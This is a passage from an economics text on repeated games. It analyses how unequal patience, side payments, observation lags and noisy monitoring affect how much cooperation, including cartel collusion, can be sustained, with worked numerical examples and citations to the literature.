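The players in each example so far have shared one discount factor, but real partners often don't. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, note that one firm may borrow at a higher interest rate than another, and that managers whose pay is tied to the share price may care more about this year's profit. When patience differs, players have different limits on how much they will cooperate, and each limit depends on what the other player does.

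### Two discount factors in one relationship

Haag and Lagunoff built their linear prisoner's dilemma to study this case. Player $i$ now has their own discount factor $\delta_i$ and chooses a degree of cooperation $p_i$. Let $\mu$ be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and $\gamma$ the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as fractions of the temptation payoff. With grim trigger as the threat, two constant choices $p_1$ and $p_2$ form an equilibrium if

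$$p_1[\mu p_2 + \gamma(1-p_2)] \le \delta_1 p_2 \quad\text{and}\quad p_2[\mu p_1 + \gamma(1-p_1)] \le \delta_2 p_1.$$

The left side of each constraint is what a player gives up in one period by cooperating. The right side is the player's discount factor times the most that player could get from the other's cooperation. Each player's cooperation therefore relaxes the other's constraint.

Haag and Lagunoff look for the pair with the highest average cooperation. When $\mu$ exceeds $\gamma$ and player 1 is less patient, the solution has four regions.

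| Discount factors ($\delta_1 \le \delta_2$) | Best constant plan |
|---|---|
| $\delta_1 \ge \mu$ | Both cooperate fully |
| $\delta_1 < \mu$ and $\delta_1\delta_2 \ge \mu\gamma + \delta_1(\mu-\gamma)$ | Player 1 chooses $\delta_1/\mu$, player 2 cooperates fully |
| $\gamma^2 \le \delta_1\delta_2 < \mu\gamma + \delta_1(\mu-\gamma)$ | Both cooperate partly |
| $\delta_1\delta_2 < \gamma^2$ | Neither cooperates |

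Take the payoffs used earlier, with a reward of 2, a temptation of 3 and a loss of 0.5, so that $\mu = 1/3$ and $\gamma = 1/6$. Two players with $\delta = 0.25$ each choose $p = 0.5$. Now give one player 0.15 and the other 0.35, which leaves the average unchanged. The product is 0.0525, which falls in the third region, where both constraints hold with equality and

$$p_1 = \frac{\delta_1\delta_2-\gamma^2}{(\delta_2+\gamma)(\mu-\gamma)}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{\delta_1\delta_2-\gamma^2}{(\delta_1+\gamma)(\mu-\gamma)}.$$

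The impatient player chooses 0.29 and the patient one 0.47, an average of about 0.38. With $\delta = 0.35$ the patient player would cooperate fully if the other did, but full cooperation isn't worthwhile with a partner who gives so little. The patient player earns less, 0.56 per period against 1.19 for the impatient one. In the equal pair each earned 1.125, so the player who became less patient is slightly better off.

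Whether players can cooperate at all depends on the product of their discount factors, which falls as the factors move apart around the same average. For example, discount factors of 0.05 and 0.6 average 0.325. Two players who both had a discount factor of 0.325 would cooperate at a level of 0.95, but this pair averages only 0.04.

Extra patience can also fail to increase cooperation. Two players with $\delta = 1/3$ cooperate fully. If their discount factors become 1/6 and 1/2, the more patient player still cooperates fully and can't do more, while the other's cooperation drops to 0.5. Haag and Lagunoff prove that, in a group of any size, spreading out the members' discount factors without changing their average never raises the highest average cooperation the group can sustain, and lowers it whenever the group was cooperating only partly.

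Smooth payoffs soften the damage. In the running example a constant plan must satisfy $c_1^2/2 \le \delta_1 c_2$ and $c_2^2/2 \le \delta_2 c_1$, and the highest efforts that do so are

$$c_1 = 2\,\delta_1^{2/3}\delta_2^{1/3}, \qquad c_2 = 2\,\delta_1^{1/3}\delta_2^{2/3}.$$

With discount factors of 0.15 and 0.35, the highest efforts the players can sustain are 0.40 and 0.53. They obtain 71% of the first-best joint payoff, compared with 75% if both discount factors are 0.25. Some cooperation is possible for any positive product of the discount factors, because a small enough effort has almost no cost.

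### Why a larger group can cooperate more

In the linear game, the size of the group makes no difference if everybody has the same discount factor. It does when they differ. Suppose two pairs with discount factors 0.15 and 0.35 merge into a group of four, and each member chooses one degree of cooperation towards all the others. The constraint for member $i$ becomes

$$p_i \le \frac{\delta_i}{\mu + \gamma\,(1-\bar p_{-i})/\bar p_{-i}},$$

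where $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average cooperation of the other members. The solution is $p = 0.3$ for the impatient members and 0.6 for the patient ones. Average cooperation rises from 0.38 to 0.45.

In a pair, the patient player would respond more to a partner's cooperation, but faces only an impatient partner, who cooperates less. In the group of four, each patient member also meets another patient member and so cooperates more. The impatient members now meet each other too, which lowers their cooperation, but by less, because they care less about the future and so react less to their partners. As the group grows, everyone faces nearly the same mix of partners, and average cooperation approaches 0.5, the level of a group whose members all have a discount factor of 0.25.

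Haag and Lagunoff's theorem guarantees that average cooperation rises as the group grows under three conditions. The original group must be large enough (at least eight members at these payoffs, though the calculation shows the effect in a pair too), $\mu$ must exceed $\gamma$, and the average discount factor of the members who do not cooperate fully must exceed $p^*\mu + (1-p^*)\gamma$, where $p^*$ is average cooperation in the original group. When the last condition fails, growth can lower average cooperation. With discount factors of 0.1 and 0.9, average cooperation is 0.65 in a pair and 0.63 in a group of four, because the impatient players no longer deal only with a full cooperator.

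These results cover only *stationary* plans, in which each member repeats the same action every period. Haag and Lagunoff defend the restriction partly by arguing that, without a common discount factor, an outside observer has no obvious way to weigh early cooperation against late cooperation. But they acknowledge that plans that change over time could give the members more.

### Trading payoffs over time

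With a common discount factor, the average values that players can reach are weighted averages of the stage-game payoffs. In the running example, the players' values sum to at most 1. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) showed that unequally patient players can exceed this limit by trading payoffs across time. The impatient player takes good payoffs early, when that player values them most, and the patient player takes them later.

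Suppose the patient player in the running example has $\delta = 0.99$ and the impatient one has $\delta = 0.9$. The table compares the steady first-best plan with two trades that reverse the roles after 15 periods. Each pair of efforts lists the patient player first.

| Plan | Efforts, first 15 periods | Efforts afterwards | Patient player's value | Impatient player's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
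| Steady | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full trade | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Partial trade | 1 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Both players prefer the full trade at the outset, but it is not an equilibrium. From period 16 on, the impatient player works for nothing, and the average value of continuing is −0.5. A player who stops working saves 0.5 once and gets 0 afterwards, so the incentive constraint would require

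$$(1-0.9)\times 0.5 \le 0.9 \times (-0.5),$$

which is false. The patient player can foresee this and has no reason to work first.

Greater patience doesn't help. If each period becomes a tenth as long, the first phase lasts 150 periods and the discount factors rise to about 0.999 and 0.99. Both players' initial values stay the same, but the impatient player still faces −0.5 in every later period. Lehrer and Pauzner make the general point that even as both players become very patient, equilibrium payoffs may stay well short of the feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minmax payoff at the outset. To be sustained, a trade must also leave each player enough to lose by deviating at every later date.

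The partial trade satisfies the same constraint, which becomes $0.05 \le 0.09$ because the impatient player earns 0.1 per period in the second phase. To keep the impatient player at an effort of 1, the patient player must keep contributing at least 0.56. The patient player's own constraints hold easily because that player's highest payoffs come later.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, analyze which payoffs are possible in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and mutual defection gives 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. A lone defector gets 9 if it is player 1 and 7 if it is player 2, while the cooperator gets 0. With suitable discount factors, the players could reach almost any pair of values up to 9 for player 1 and 7 for player 2. But no equilibrium gives them 8.9 and 6.9, whatever their discount factors, because one player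 would have to exploit the other for a while and then accept 0 forever, when player 1 can always secure 4 and player 2 can always secure 2.

If player 2 is much more patient than player 1, the pair can support values of up to 9 for player 1 but only up to 5.4 for player 2, which is the most player 2 can earn in the stage game while player 1 still gets 4. In effect, the need to keep the impatient player in the relationship limits what the patient player can earn in the long run.

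Players with the same preferences can sometimes trade too. *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2023) lets a player's rate of time preference vary with the level of consumption, so differences in patience can arise during the game and create gains from trade.

### An experiment on trading over time

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people find these trades. They recruited 204 participants at Princeton to play a game with two good outcomes. One pays the first player 6 and the second 1, and the other pays the first player 1 and the second 6. If the players fail to coordinate, both get 0.

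The experimenters created different discount factors by giving each player a separate probability that the next round would count towards that player's earnings. Participants always played blocks of 12 rounds and learned only afterwards which rounds had counted. Each session used one combination of probabilities. Participants played ten repeated games with changing partners, and each pair could chat before each game.

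The table shows how often pairs followed one of two patterns throughout the first 12 rounds of the last five games. "Trade" means that one player got the high payoff for the first few rounds and the other got it in every later round.

| Probability that the next round counts | Taking turns | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% |

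When the continuation probability is 90% for the patient player and 30% for the impatient one, a trade that gives the impatient player the first two rounds and the patient player the rest yields average values of 5.55 points for the impatient player and 5.05 for the patient one, a total of 10.6. Taking turns, with the impatient player going first, yields a total of 8.2, and a pair with equal discount factors can get at most 7. Of the pairs that traded, 70% gave the impatient player three rounds instead of two, which lowers the total only to 10.5.

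Small differences in patience also helped by settling who should get the high payoff first, even when they were too small to create much gain from trade. When both players had 30%, each badly wanted to go first, and a tenth of conversations ended without agreement. With 40% and 30%, over 99% ended in agreement, usually with the less patient player going first.

The experiment provides much less evidence about incentive constraints. Each good outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so a player who expects the other to follow the agreement gains nothing by deviating in any round. Participants had to find the trade and trust each other to stick to it, but none had to resist a temptation like the one the impatient player faces under the full trade in the running example.

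### Cartels with patient and impatient firms

Firms that sell identical goods can divide the market as they like, which gives them a simple way to compensate an impatient member. Suppose that they charge the monopoly price and firm $i$ serves a share $s_i$ of the buyers. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, writes the constraint against undercutting as

$$s_i \ge 1 - \delta_i.$$

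An impatient firm therefore needs a larger share. Since the shares of $n$ firms add up to 1, all the constraints can hold only if the average discount factor is at least $(n-1)/n$. Harrington (1989) established this condition for stationary agreements in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, and Obara and Zincenko extended it to agreements that change over time. For example, two firms with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3 can collude if the second firm gets between 70% and 80% of the buyers, but not if they split the market equally, because the second firm's discount factor is below 1/2.

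Spreading the discount factors around an unchanged average does not hurt cooperation here, as it does in Haag and Lagunoff's game. The patient firm can spare some of its share, and giving it to the impatient firm removes that firm's temptation to deviate. Haag and Lagunoff's players could not transfer value this way, because helping a partner more was itself an action that reduced the player's own payoff.

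The constraints usually leave a range of possible market shares, so the firms have to bargain. In Harrington's model, they split the market equally whenever both discount factors exceed 1/2. Andersson attributes the equal split to the assumption that the agreement is the same in every period. Each firm's total profit is then a fixed multiple of its profit per period, and such multiples don't affect the outcome of the bargaining rule Harrington uses.

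Andersson has the firms make alternating offers instead, with delay hurting the impatient firm more. If the patient firm makes the first offer and the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.9, it gets 69% of the market. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, it gets only 30%, because its rival would cheat with a share below 70%. Impatience weakens a firm's bargaining position but also raises the share it needs to keep it from cheating, so whether it ends up with more or less of the market depends on how impatient it is.

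A constant agreement isn't always the best one for the patient firm. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) studies a cartel with a leader that is at least as patient as the others, and finds the equilibrium with the highest profit for the leader. When the leader has $\delta = 0.92$ and six followers have $\delta = 0.9$, the best constant agreement gives each follower 10% of the market and the leader 40%. The leader does better by first serving the whole market for six periods, at prices that rise from 53% of the monopoly price to 90%, and then starting the constant agreement. The followers accept selling nothing at first because they would lose their future share if they undercut, and the low early prices keep the gain from undercutting small.

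The citric acid and lysine cartels also began with gradually rising prices. Ortner shows that this pattern doesn't require unequal patience, since the rising phase would last five periods with seven equally patient firms. If the agreement gives more weight to the followers' profits, the less patient firms instead serve the whole market first, at the monopoly price, much as Lehrer and Pauzner's impatient player takes good payoffs early. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, also finds a collusive path on which the less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually cede it.

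### One constraint instead of several

Players who can pay each other can share the gains from cooperation without having a market to divide. Kranz (2012), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, gives an example of two players with the same $\delta$ but different payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Defecting while the other cooperates would give player 1 a payoff of 5, or player 2 a payoff of 6. Mutual defection gives 0 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Under grim trigger, player 1 cooperates if $\delta \ge 0.2$, but player 2 needs $\delta \ge 0.8$.

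At $\delta = 0.7$, the players can still cooperate most of the time if player 2 defects in every fourth period while player 1 goes on cooperating, because this gives player 2 more to lose. Payments work better. Suppose that, from the second period on, player 1 pays player 2 an amount worth 1.5 when discounted back to the previous period's actions. Player 1's net payoff is then 2.5 and player 2's is 3.5, and both cooperate if $\delta \ge 0.5$. Player 1 can refuse to pay, but refusing ends the cooperation, so player 1 will pay whenever $\delta \ge 0.375$.

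We can find the threshold of 0.5 without working out the payment. When we add the two players' constraints, the payments cancel, because what one pays the other receives. For any constant plan $a$, the sum is

$$(1-\delta)\sum_i G_i(a) \le \delta\left(\sum_i u_i(a) - \sum_i v_i^P\right).$$

Here the deviation gains are 1 and 4, the joint payoff is 6 and the punishments are worth 1 in total, so the pooled constraint is $5(1-\delta) \le 5\delta$. The players can sustain a plan with payments if and only if it satisfies the pooled constraint. The constraint is sufficient because, if it holds and one player's own constraint fails, the other player has enough slack to cover the shortfall with a payment.

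Kranz and Goldlücke derived this result for repeated games in 2010, and Kranz's later paper extends it to games in which the players' options change over time. The result explains why the best plan is constant even for players in quite different positions. Future payoffs affect the pooled constraint only through their total value, so the argument for symmetric players, who also shared one constraint, applies to the joint payoff.

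Suppose that in the running example effort costs player 1 $c^2/2$ and player 2 four times as much. At the first-best, player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0.25. The joint payoff is 0.625, but player 1 loses 0.25 per period and would never agree to this without payments. The deviation gains are 0.5 and 0.125, which also add up to 0.625, so with payments the players can sustain the first-best if $\delta \ge 1/2$. At exactly 1/2, player 2 pays 0.75 in each period from the second on. The best constant plan without payments gives them only 84% of the first-best joint payoff at this $\delta$. For lower discount factors, with payments each player can choose a fraction $2\delta$ of their first-best effort, and together they get a share $4\delta(1-\delta)$ of the first-best payoff, the same share as when their costs were equal.

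Payments also simplify punishments. In the original running example at $\delta = 1/2$, a player who cheats on $c = 1$ can pay a fine of 1 in the next period, after which both return to the plan. The fine takes away the whole value of the deviator's future, so it deters cheating exactly as well as grim trigger does. Unlike penance, a fine wastes no effort, and the victim gains by accepting it. The players need a costly punishment only if somebody refuses to pay.

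Kranz notes that the citric acid and lysine cartels used a scheme of this kind, requiring a member that exceeded its sales quota to buy the product from its competitors in the next period. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies firms that can see one another's sales but not prices. In its class of symmetric markets, punishing all firms equally can't sustain any collusion, but payments from firms that exceed their quotas to firms that fall short of theirs can.

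This argument requires money to be worth as much to the payer as to the receiver, which rules out players who are too poor to pay or who value an extra dollar very differently. It also requires the players to share a discount factor. Otherwise a payment promised for next year is worth more to the patient player than to the impatient one, and the payments no longer cancel when we add the constraints.

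### Computing the equilibrium payoffs

Upfront payments let the players divide the joint payoff in any way that leaves each of them at least their worst equilibrium value. The highest joint value and each player's lowest value, $n+1$ numbers in all, therefore describe everything that $n$ players can achieve. Kranz finds them with a version of the iteration that converged to the best symmetric value. It starts with a joint value that is certainly too high and punishment values that are certainly too low. Each round lists the action combinations that satisfy the pooled constraint at the current values. The highest joint payoff on the list becomes the new joint value, and the combinations that leave each player the least after a best reply give the new punishment values. Repeating this brings all the numbers closer to the true ones.

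Without payments, a few numbers aren't enough to describe the set of equilibrium payoffs. Moving value from player 2 to player 1 tomorrow may reduce player 2's payoff by more than it raises player 1's, and the rate of exchange depends on the payoffs they start from. The method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) therefore iterates on the whole set of payoff combinations. It starts from a set that contains every equilibrium payoff and, in each round, keeps only the payoffs that continuation payoffs in the current set can support. The sets shrink towards the set of equilibrium payoffs.

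In practice the computation stops after finitely many rounds, when the set is still slightly too large. To check how far off it is, Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003) suggest shrinking the set by 2% or 3% and running one more round. If the shrunken set grows, every payoff in the result is an equilibrium payoff, and the true set lies between that result and the set before shrinking.

Abreu and Sannikov (2014) made the two-player case much faster to compute. They proved that, when players can coordinate on a random draw, the set of equilibrium payoffs is a polygon with at most three times as many corners as the stage game has action pairs. With continuous actions this bound is infinite, so the usual remedy is to replace the interval of actions with a grid. Even a hundred effort levels per player give ten thousand pairs to check in every iteration.

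Restricting effort to a coarse grid can also determine whether players can cooperate. In the running example, players with $\delta = 0.04$ can't cooperate at all if effort must be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. With continuous effort, they could choose 0.08 and obtain 15% of the first-best payoff.

In the duopoly, a grid can make collusion look easier to sustain than it is. If firms can choose only multiples of 0.05, the best deviation from the joint optimum earns 0.14 instead of 0.1406, which hardly matters. But the grid also creates a new Nash equilibrium in which both firms produce 0.35 and earn 0.105, less than the 0.111 they earn in the equilibrium with continuous quantities. If the firms threaten to revert to the new equilibrium, the critical discount factor falls from 0.53 to 0.43. Anyone who computes equilibria on a grid should therefore refine it and check that the results converge.

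Ortner chooses how much weight to give each firm's profit, attaches a multiplier (the gain in weighted profit from slightly relaxing the constraint) to every incentive constraint in every period, and solves for the multipliers without using the grid or the set. This gives the best agreement for those weights without computing the best agreements for other weights, and it works with continuous prices and unequal discount factors. However, it relies on a simple feature of price competition, that a firm's gain from cheating depends only on the current price and its own market share.

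## Discount rates, observation lags and noisy observation

The discount factor $\delta = e^{-\rho\Delta}$ depends on the players' impatience, measured by the annual discount rate $\rho$, and on the lag $\Delta$, in years, before the other players can see a deviation and act on it. If a firm can change its output every day but its rivals learn its sales only once a year, $\Delta$ is one year.

### The longest lag

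Nash reversion sustains a constant plan if $\delta \ge G/(G+S)$, where $G$ is the deviation gain and $S$ the surplus over the Nash payoff. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the lag:

$$\rho\Delta \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{G}\right).$$

In the running example, $G$ and $S$ are equal at $c = 1$, so full cooperation requires $\rho\Delta \le \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It is possible with an observation lag of up to about 14 years if players discount at 5% a year, and up to about 8 months if they discount at 100% a year.

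| Plan | Limit on $\rho\Delta$ | Longest lag at 5% a year | Longest lag at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, $c = 1$ | 0.69 | 14 years | 8 months |
| Running example, $c = 0.5$ | 1.39 | 28 years | 17 months |
| Cournot joint optimum, 2 firms | 0.64 | 13 years | 8 months |
| Cournot joint optimum, 10 firms | 0.29 | 6 years | 3 months |
| Cournot joint optimum, 100 firms | 0.04 | 9 months | 2 weeks |

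The right-hand column is less extreme than it looks, because players also discount for the chance that the relationship ends. If it ends at a constant rate $h$ per year, their total discount rate is $\rho + h$. A pair with a discount rate of 5% whose relationship lasts two years on average ($h = 0.5$) discounts at 55% a year, and can sustain $c = 1$ only if the lag is below about 15 months.

The longer the lag, the less cooperation the players can sustain. At a discount rate of 5% a year and a lag of 20 years, the best sustainable effort in the running example is 0.74, which still yields 93% of the first-best payoff. If players respond within a day at the same discount rate, they can sustain a plan even when the deviation gain is 7,300 times the surplus, because the deviator gets the gain for one day and loses the surplus permanently. So when players see each other's actions exactly and quickly,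 the incentive constraint excludes very little.

### When the lag is zero

If $\Delta = 0$ and players can react instantly, strategies that work in every discrete game can fail to determine what happens. Panov (2022), in *Agreements of Continuous-Time Games*, repeats an example from Bergin and MacLeod (1993). Two players cooperate at time 0, and at every later time they cooperate if both have always cooperated before, and defect otherwise. Perpetual cooperation fits this rule, but so does cooperating up to and including noon and defecting at every moment after noon. At any moment after noon, somebody has already defected, so the rule prescribes defection, and there is no first moment of defection at which anyone broke the rule. In discrete time there would be a first period of defection, and the rule would forbid it.

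Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as discrete time on an infinitely fine grid, and limit how many times a player can change actions. They prove that for every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the continuous game, and every small tolerance $\varepsilon$, any sufficiently fine grid has a nearby plan from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Panov objects that such restrictions rule out many games of interest, and instead defines an *agreement*, which lists the path the players should follow and, after every sequence of deviations by one player at a time, a new path to follow from then on. A strategy is a plan for departing from the agreement while the other players follow whichever path is in force at each moment. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if, after any history, no such plan is worth more to a player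 than following the agreement.

This approach removes the ambiguity because the agreement specifies a path, which need not be derived from the strategies. It also shows how continuous time can differ from discrete time. Panov's example is a prisoner's dilemma that lasts from time 0 to time 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the players agree to cooperate until the end and to defect forever after any defection. A player who defects at time $t$ gets 5 for an instant of zero length, then at most 1 instead of 4 for the rest of the game. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing even though everyone knows when the game ends.

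Cooperation unravels from the last period on any grid, however fine. The theorem of Simon and Stinchcombe reconciles the two results. With periods of length $\Delta$, a player who defects in the last period gains only $\Delta$, so cooperating to the end is almost an equilibrium when $\Delta$ is small. Experiments would have to test whether people ignore gains that small.

### Why acting faster can hurt when signals are noisy

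So far, shorter lags have only helped, because players observed each other's actions exactly. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) distinguish between lowering the interest rate, shortening the period over which actions stay fixed, and shortening the delay before players receive accumulated information. With exact observation, all three changes have the same effect. With noisy observation, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when the interest rate is already low.

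The running example shows why. Suppose the players cannot see each other's effort, but at the end of each period they both see a signal equal to their average total effort over the period plus normally distributed noise. The noise partly averages out over time, so its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt\Delta$, where $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\Delta$ is the period length in years. If one player stops working when the plan is $c = 1$, the mean of the signal falls by two standard deviations when periods last a year, but by only 0.28 when they last a week.

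The players agree to punish if the signal falls more than $k$ standard deviations below $2c$. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of this when both comply, and $L$ the resulting fall in each player's average value. A player who cuts effort by a small amount $x$ saves $cx$ and raises the probability of punishment by $x\,\varphi(k)\sqrt\Delta/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Complying is therefore optimal if

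$$(1-\delta)\,c \le \delta L\,\frac{\varphi(k)\sqrt\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

With exact observation, the most tempting deviation was to stop working altogether. With noisy observation, a slight cut in effort is the hardest to deter, because the last bit of effort is the most burdensome and a small shortfall is hard to distinguish from noise.

Punishments now occur even if nobody cheats, and they lower the plan's value by $\delta\alpha L/(1-\delta)$. Substituting the smallest $L$ that satisfies the constraint gives

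$$V = c - \frac{c^2}{2} - \ell c, \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\Delta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\varphi(k)}.$$

With the new term, players can no longer always sustain some small amount of cooperation. They could before because the benefit was proportional to $c$ and the temptation to $c^2$. The loss from false alarms is also proportional to $c$, so if $\ell$ is 1 or more, no effort is worthwhile, however small.

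As the period gets shorter, $\sigma/\sqrt\Delta$ grows without limit. The players can offset this a little by choosing a higher $k$, which makes false alarms rarer relative to justified ones. But a higher $k$ also detects less cheating, so the punishment must be harsher, and $L$ cannot exceed $V$ because a player can always secure 0 by doing nothing. The table shows how much of the first-best payoff the best plan of this kind yields at a discount rate of 5% a year.

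| Length of period | Exact observation | Noisy signal |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 100% | 0% |
| One month | 100% | 10% |
| Three months | 100% | 36% |
| One year | 100% | 61% |
| Five years | 100% | 78% |

The best period length is neither very short nor very long. With periods shorter than about 20 days, the players cannot cooperate at all. Very long periods also work poorly because the punishment comes too late. With 30-year periods, players get at most 69% even if they observe effort exactly.

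The table also shows why delaying information can help players cooperate. Suppose the players can change their effort every week but see the signal only once a year, averaged over the year. They learn nothing during the year that would justify changing effort, so they can cooperate about as well as players who set their effort annually.

### What a cartel can do with a noisy price

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two firms that sell identical goods and choose quantities. The firms see only the market price, which depends on total output and on noise that arrives continuously. They prove that as the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the firms' highest equilibrium profits fall to the Nash level. Collusion remains impossible even in a version of the model where prices are correlated over time and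 the price level alone shows whether the firms are colluding.

Firms can judge each other more reliably with one test on two periods of data than with two separate tests on one period each, but firms that see the first period's price will react to it. After a low price, each firm wants to cut output to avoid a price war and expects its rival to cut too. Since the rival will make part of the cut, each firm has a reason to overproduce in the first period. A longer review therefore works only if the firms cannot see or use the interim data.

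The firms can't punish only the guilty firm, because a low price shows that somebody overproduced but not who. If they shift future profit from firm 1 to firm 2 after a low price, firm 1 has a reason to restrain its output, but firm 2 has a reason to overproduce because it gains when the price is low. The impossibility result therefore holds even if the firms can pay each other.

The lysine cartel first tried to collude by setting a target price, and failed. At a meeting in Chicago, European producers blamed the American firm ADM for low prices, and ADM's representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then switched to quotas with compensating purchases, using a trade association to collect each firm's sales every month. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this changed both features that had made collusion impossible, since the data arrived in monthly totals and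 showed which firm was at fault.

Their later paper, *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010), shows that the kind of information also matters. Some information arrives continuously, like a team's gradual progress on a project, and some arrives in sudden events, such as accidents and breakdowns. When two players act very frequently, they can use sudden events either to punish both or to shift value from one to the other, but they can use continuous information only to shift value.

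The reason is the rate of false alarms. Cheating for one short period gains an amount proportional to $\Delta$, so deterrence requires that cheating raise the probability of punishment in proportion to $\Delta$. With continuous information, this requires a false-alarm probability of roughly $\sqrt\Delta$ per period, which is far larger than $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is small, whereas with sudden events the false-alarm probability is proportional to $\Delta$.

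Suppose the players in the running example learn about effort only through breakdowns. If both choose $c = 1$, a breakdown happens once in ten years on average, and each unit of missing effort adds one breakdown a year. If each breakdown triggers a punishment, the false-alarm cost $\ell$ is $0.1/1 = 0.1$ for any short period. The plan then yields 0.4, or 80% of the first-best payoff, whether the players act every day or every minute.

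According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, Pearce and colleagues found that symmetric punishments cannot sustain any cooperation between players who act frequently if the only events are successes rather than bad news. In a short period there is usually no success even if everybody works hard, so players who punished each other for the lack of one would be doing so almost all the time.

### Patience relative to detectability

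Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, combine patience and the quality of observation in a single ratio. Their results cover games with finitely many actions in which every signal is possible whatever the players do, which excludes exact observation. Let $p(y|a)$ be the probability of signal $y$ when the players choose actions $a$, and suppose that player $i$ deviates, which changes the actions to $a'$. The *detectability* of this deviation is

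$$\chi^2 = \sum_y p(y|a)\left(\frac{p(y|a) - p(y|a')}{p(y|a)}\right)^2,$$

the average squared proportional change in the probability of each signal. If the deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged, it is zero.

Their first theorem limits how much cooperation any Nash equilibrium can support. Take the mix of actions that the equilibrium produces over the whole game, weighting each period by its share of the discounted total. For every player and every possible way of deviating,

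$$\text{deviation gain} \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times \text{detectability}\times \text{payoff variance}},$$

where all three quantities are averages over this mix of actions. The bound holds whoever sees the signals, even if a neutral mediator collects them all and privately advises each player what to do.

A player has no reason to comply unless future payoffs vary with the signals, and the less informative the signals are, the more payoffs have to vary to provide the same incentive. But stage-game payoffs can vary only so much, and because of discounting the variation must come fairly soon. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up the required variance over all periods and compare it with the variance available. A plan can provide very strong incentives in one period by making everything afterwards depend on it, but this leaves less variation for other periods. Because the sum accounts for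 this trade-off, the bound grows only with the square root of $1/(1-\delta)$. Earlier bounds, which looked at one history at a time, grew with $1/(1-\delta)$.

Therefore, for any game and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $k > 0$ such that if detectability divided by $1-\delta$ is below $k$ for every deviation, no player in any equilibrium can gain more than $\varepsilon$ per period on average by deviating from the mix of actions. Players then behave almost as they would in a one-shot game.

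The second theorem gives the converse. Suppose all players see the same signals, each player's action affects a separate, independent part of them, and the players' payoffs can vary independently. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a larger number $k$ such that the players can sustain every feasible payoff combination that is at least as good for everyone as some average of Nash payoffs, except those within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary of this set. This holds if detectability divided by $1-\delta$ exceeds $k$ for every deviation that always disobeys the plan, and the probability of each signal divided by $1-\delta$ also exceeds $k$, so that no signal is too rare to be useful.

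One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. A separate signal reports each player's action correctly with probability $\pi$. Detectability is then $(2\pi-1)^2/[\pi(1-\pi)]$, and the players' average payoff cannot exceed the larger of 1/2 and

$$1 - \frac15\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{(2\pi-1)^2}.$$

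At $\delta = 0.9$ and signal accuracy $\pi = 0.6$, the bound is 0.87. If accuracy falls to 0.55, the bound drops to 0.5, and players need $\delta = 0.99$ to raise it to 0.95 at that accuracy. Halving the amount by which accuracy exceeds 0.5 reduces detectability about fourfold, so players need to be about four times as patient to compensate.

The theorems do not determine exactly when cooperation becomes possible. When the players in this example act very frequently, the ratio must be at least 2 for each player to get a payoff of 0.9, but the proof guarantees this payoff only if the ratio is at least about 340.

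Frequent action is a borderline case for the theorems. In the running example with continuous noise, a cut of $x$ in effort has a detectability of about $x^2\Delta/\sigma^2$, and $1-\delta$ is about $\rho\Delta$. Their ratio is about $x^2/(\rho\sigma^2)$, which does not depend on the period length $\Delta$. The weekly players in the table therefore learn as much per unit of discounting as the monthly players. They fail because they share a single signal and can only punish both players at once. With a separate signal for each player's effort, they could shift value from the apparent offender to the other player, as the second theorem requires.

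### Players who don't know the discount factor

Players may not know $\delta$ precisely, especially if it depends on future interest rates or on how long the relationship will last. In the running example, this uncertainty lowers payoffs only a little. If players know only that $\delta$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, they can choose $c = 0.6$, which grim trigger sustains throughout this range, and obtain 84% of the first-best payoff.

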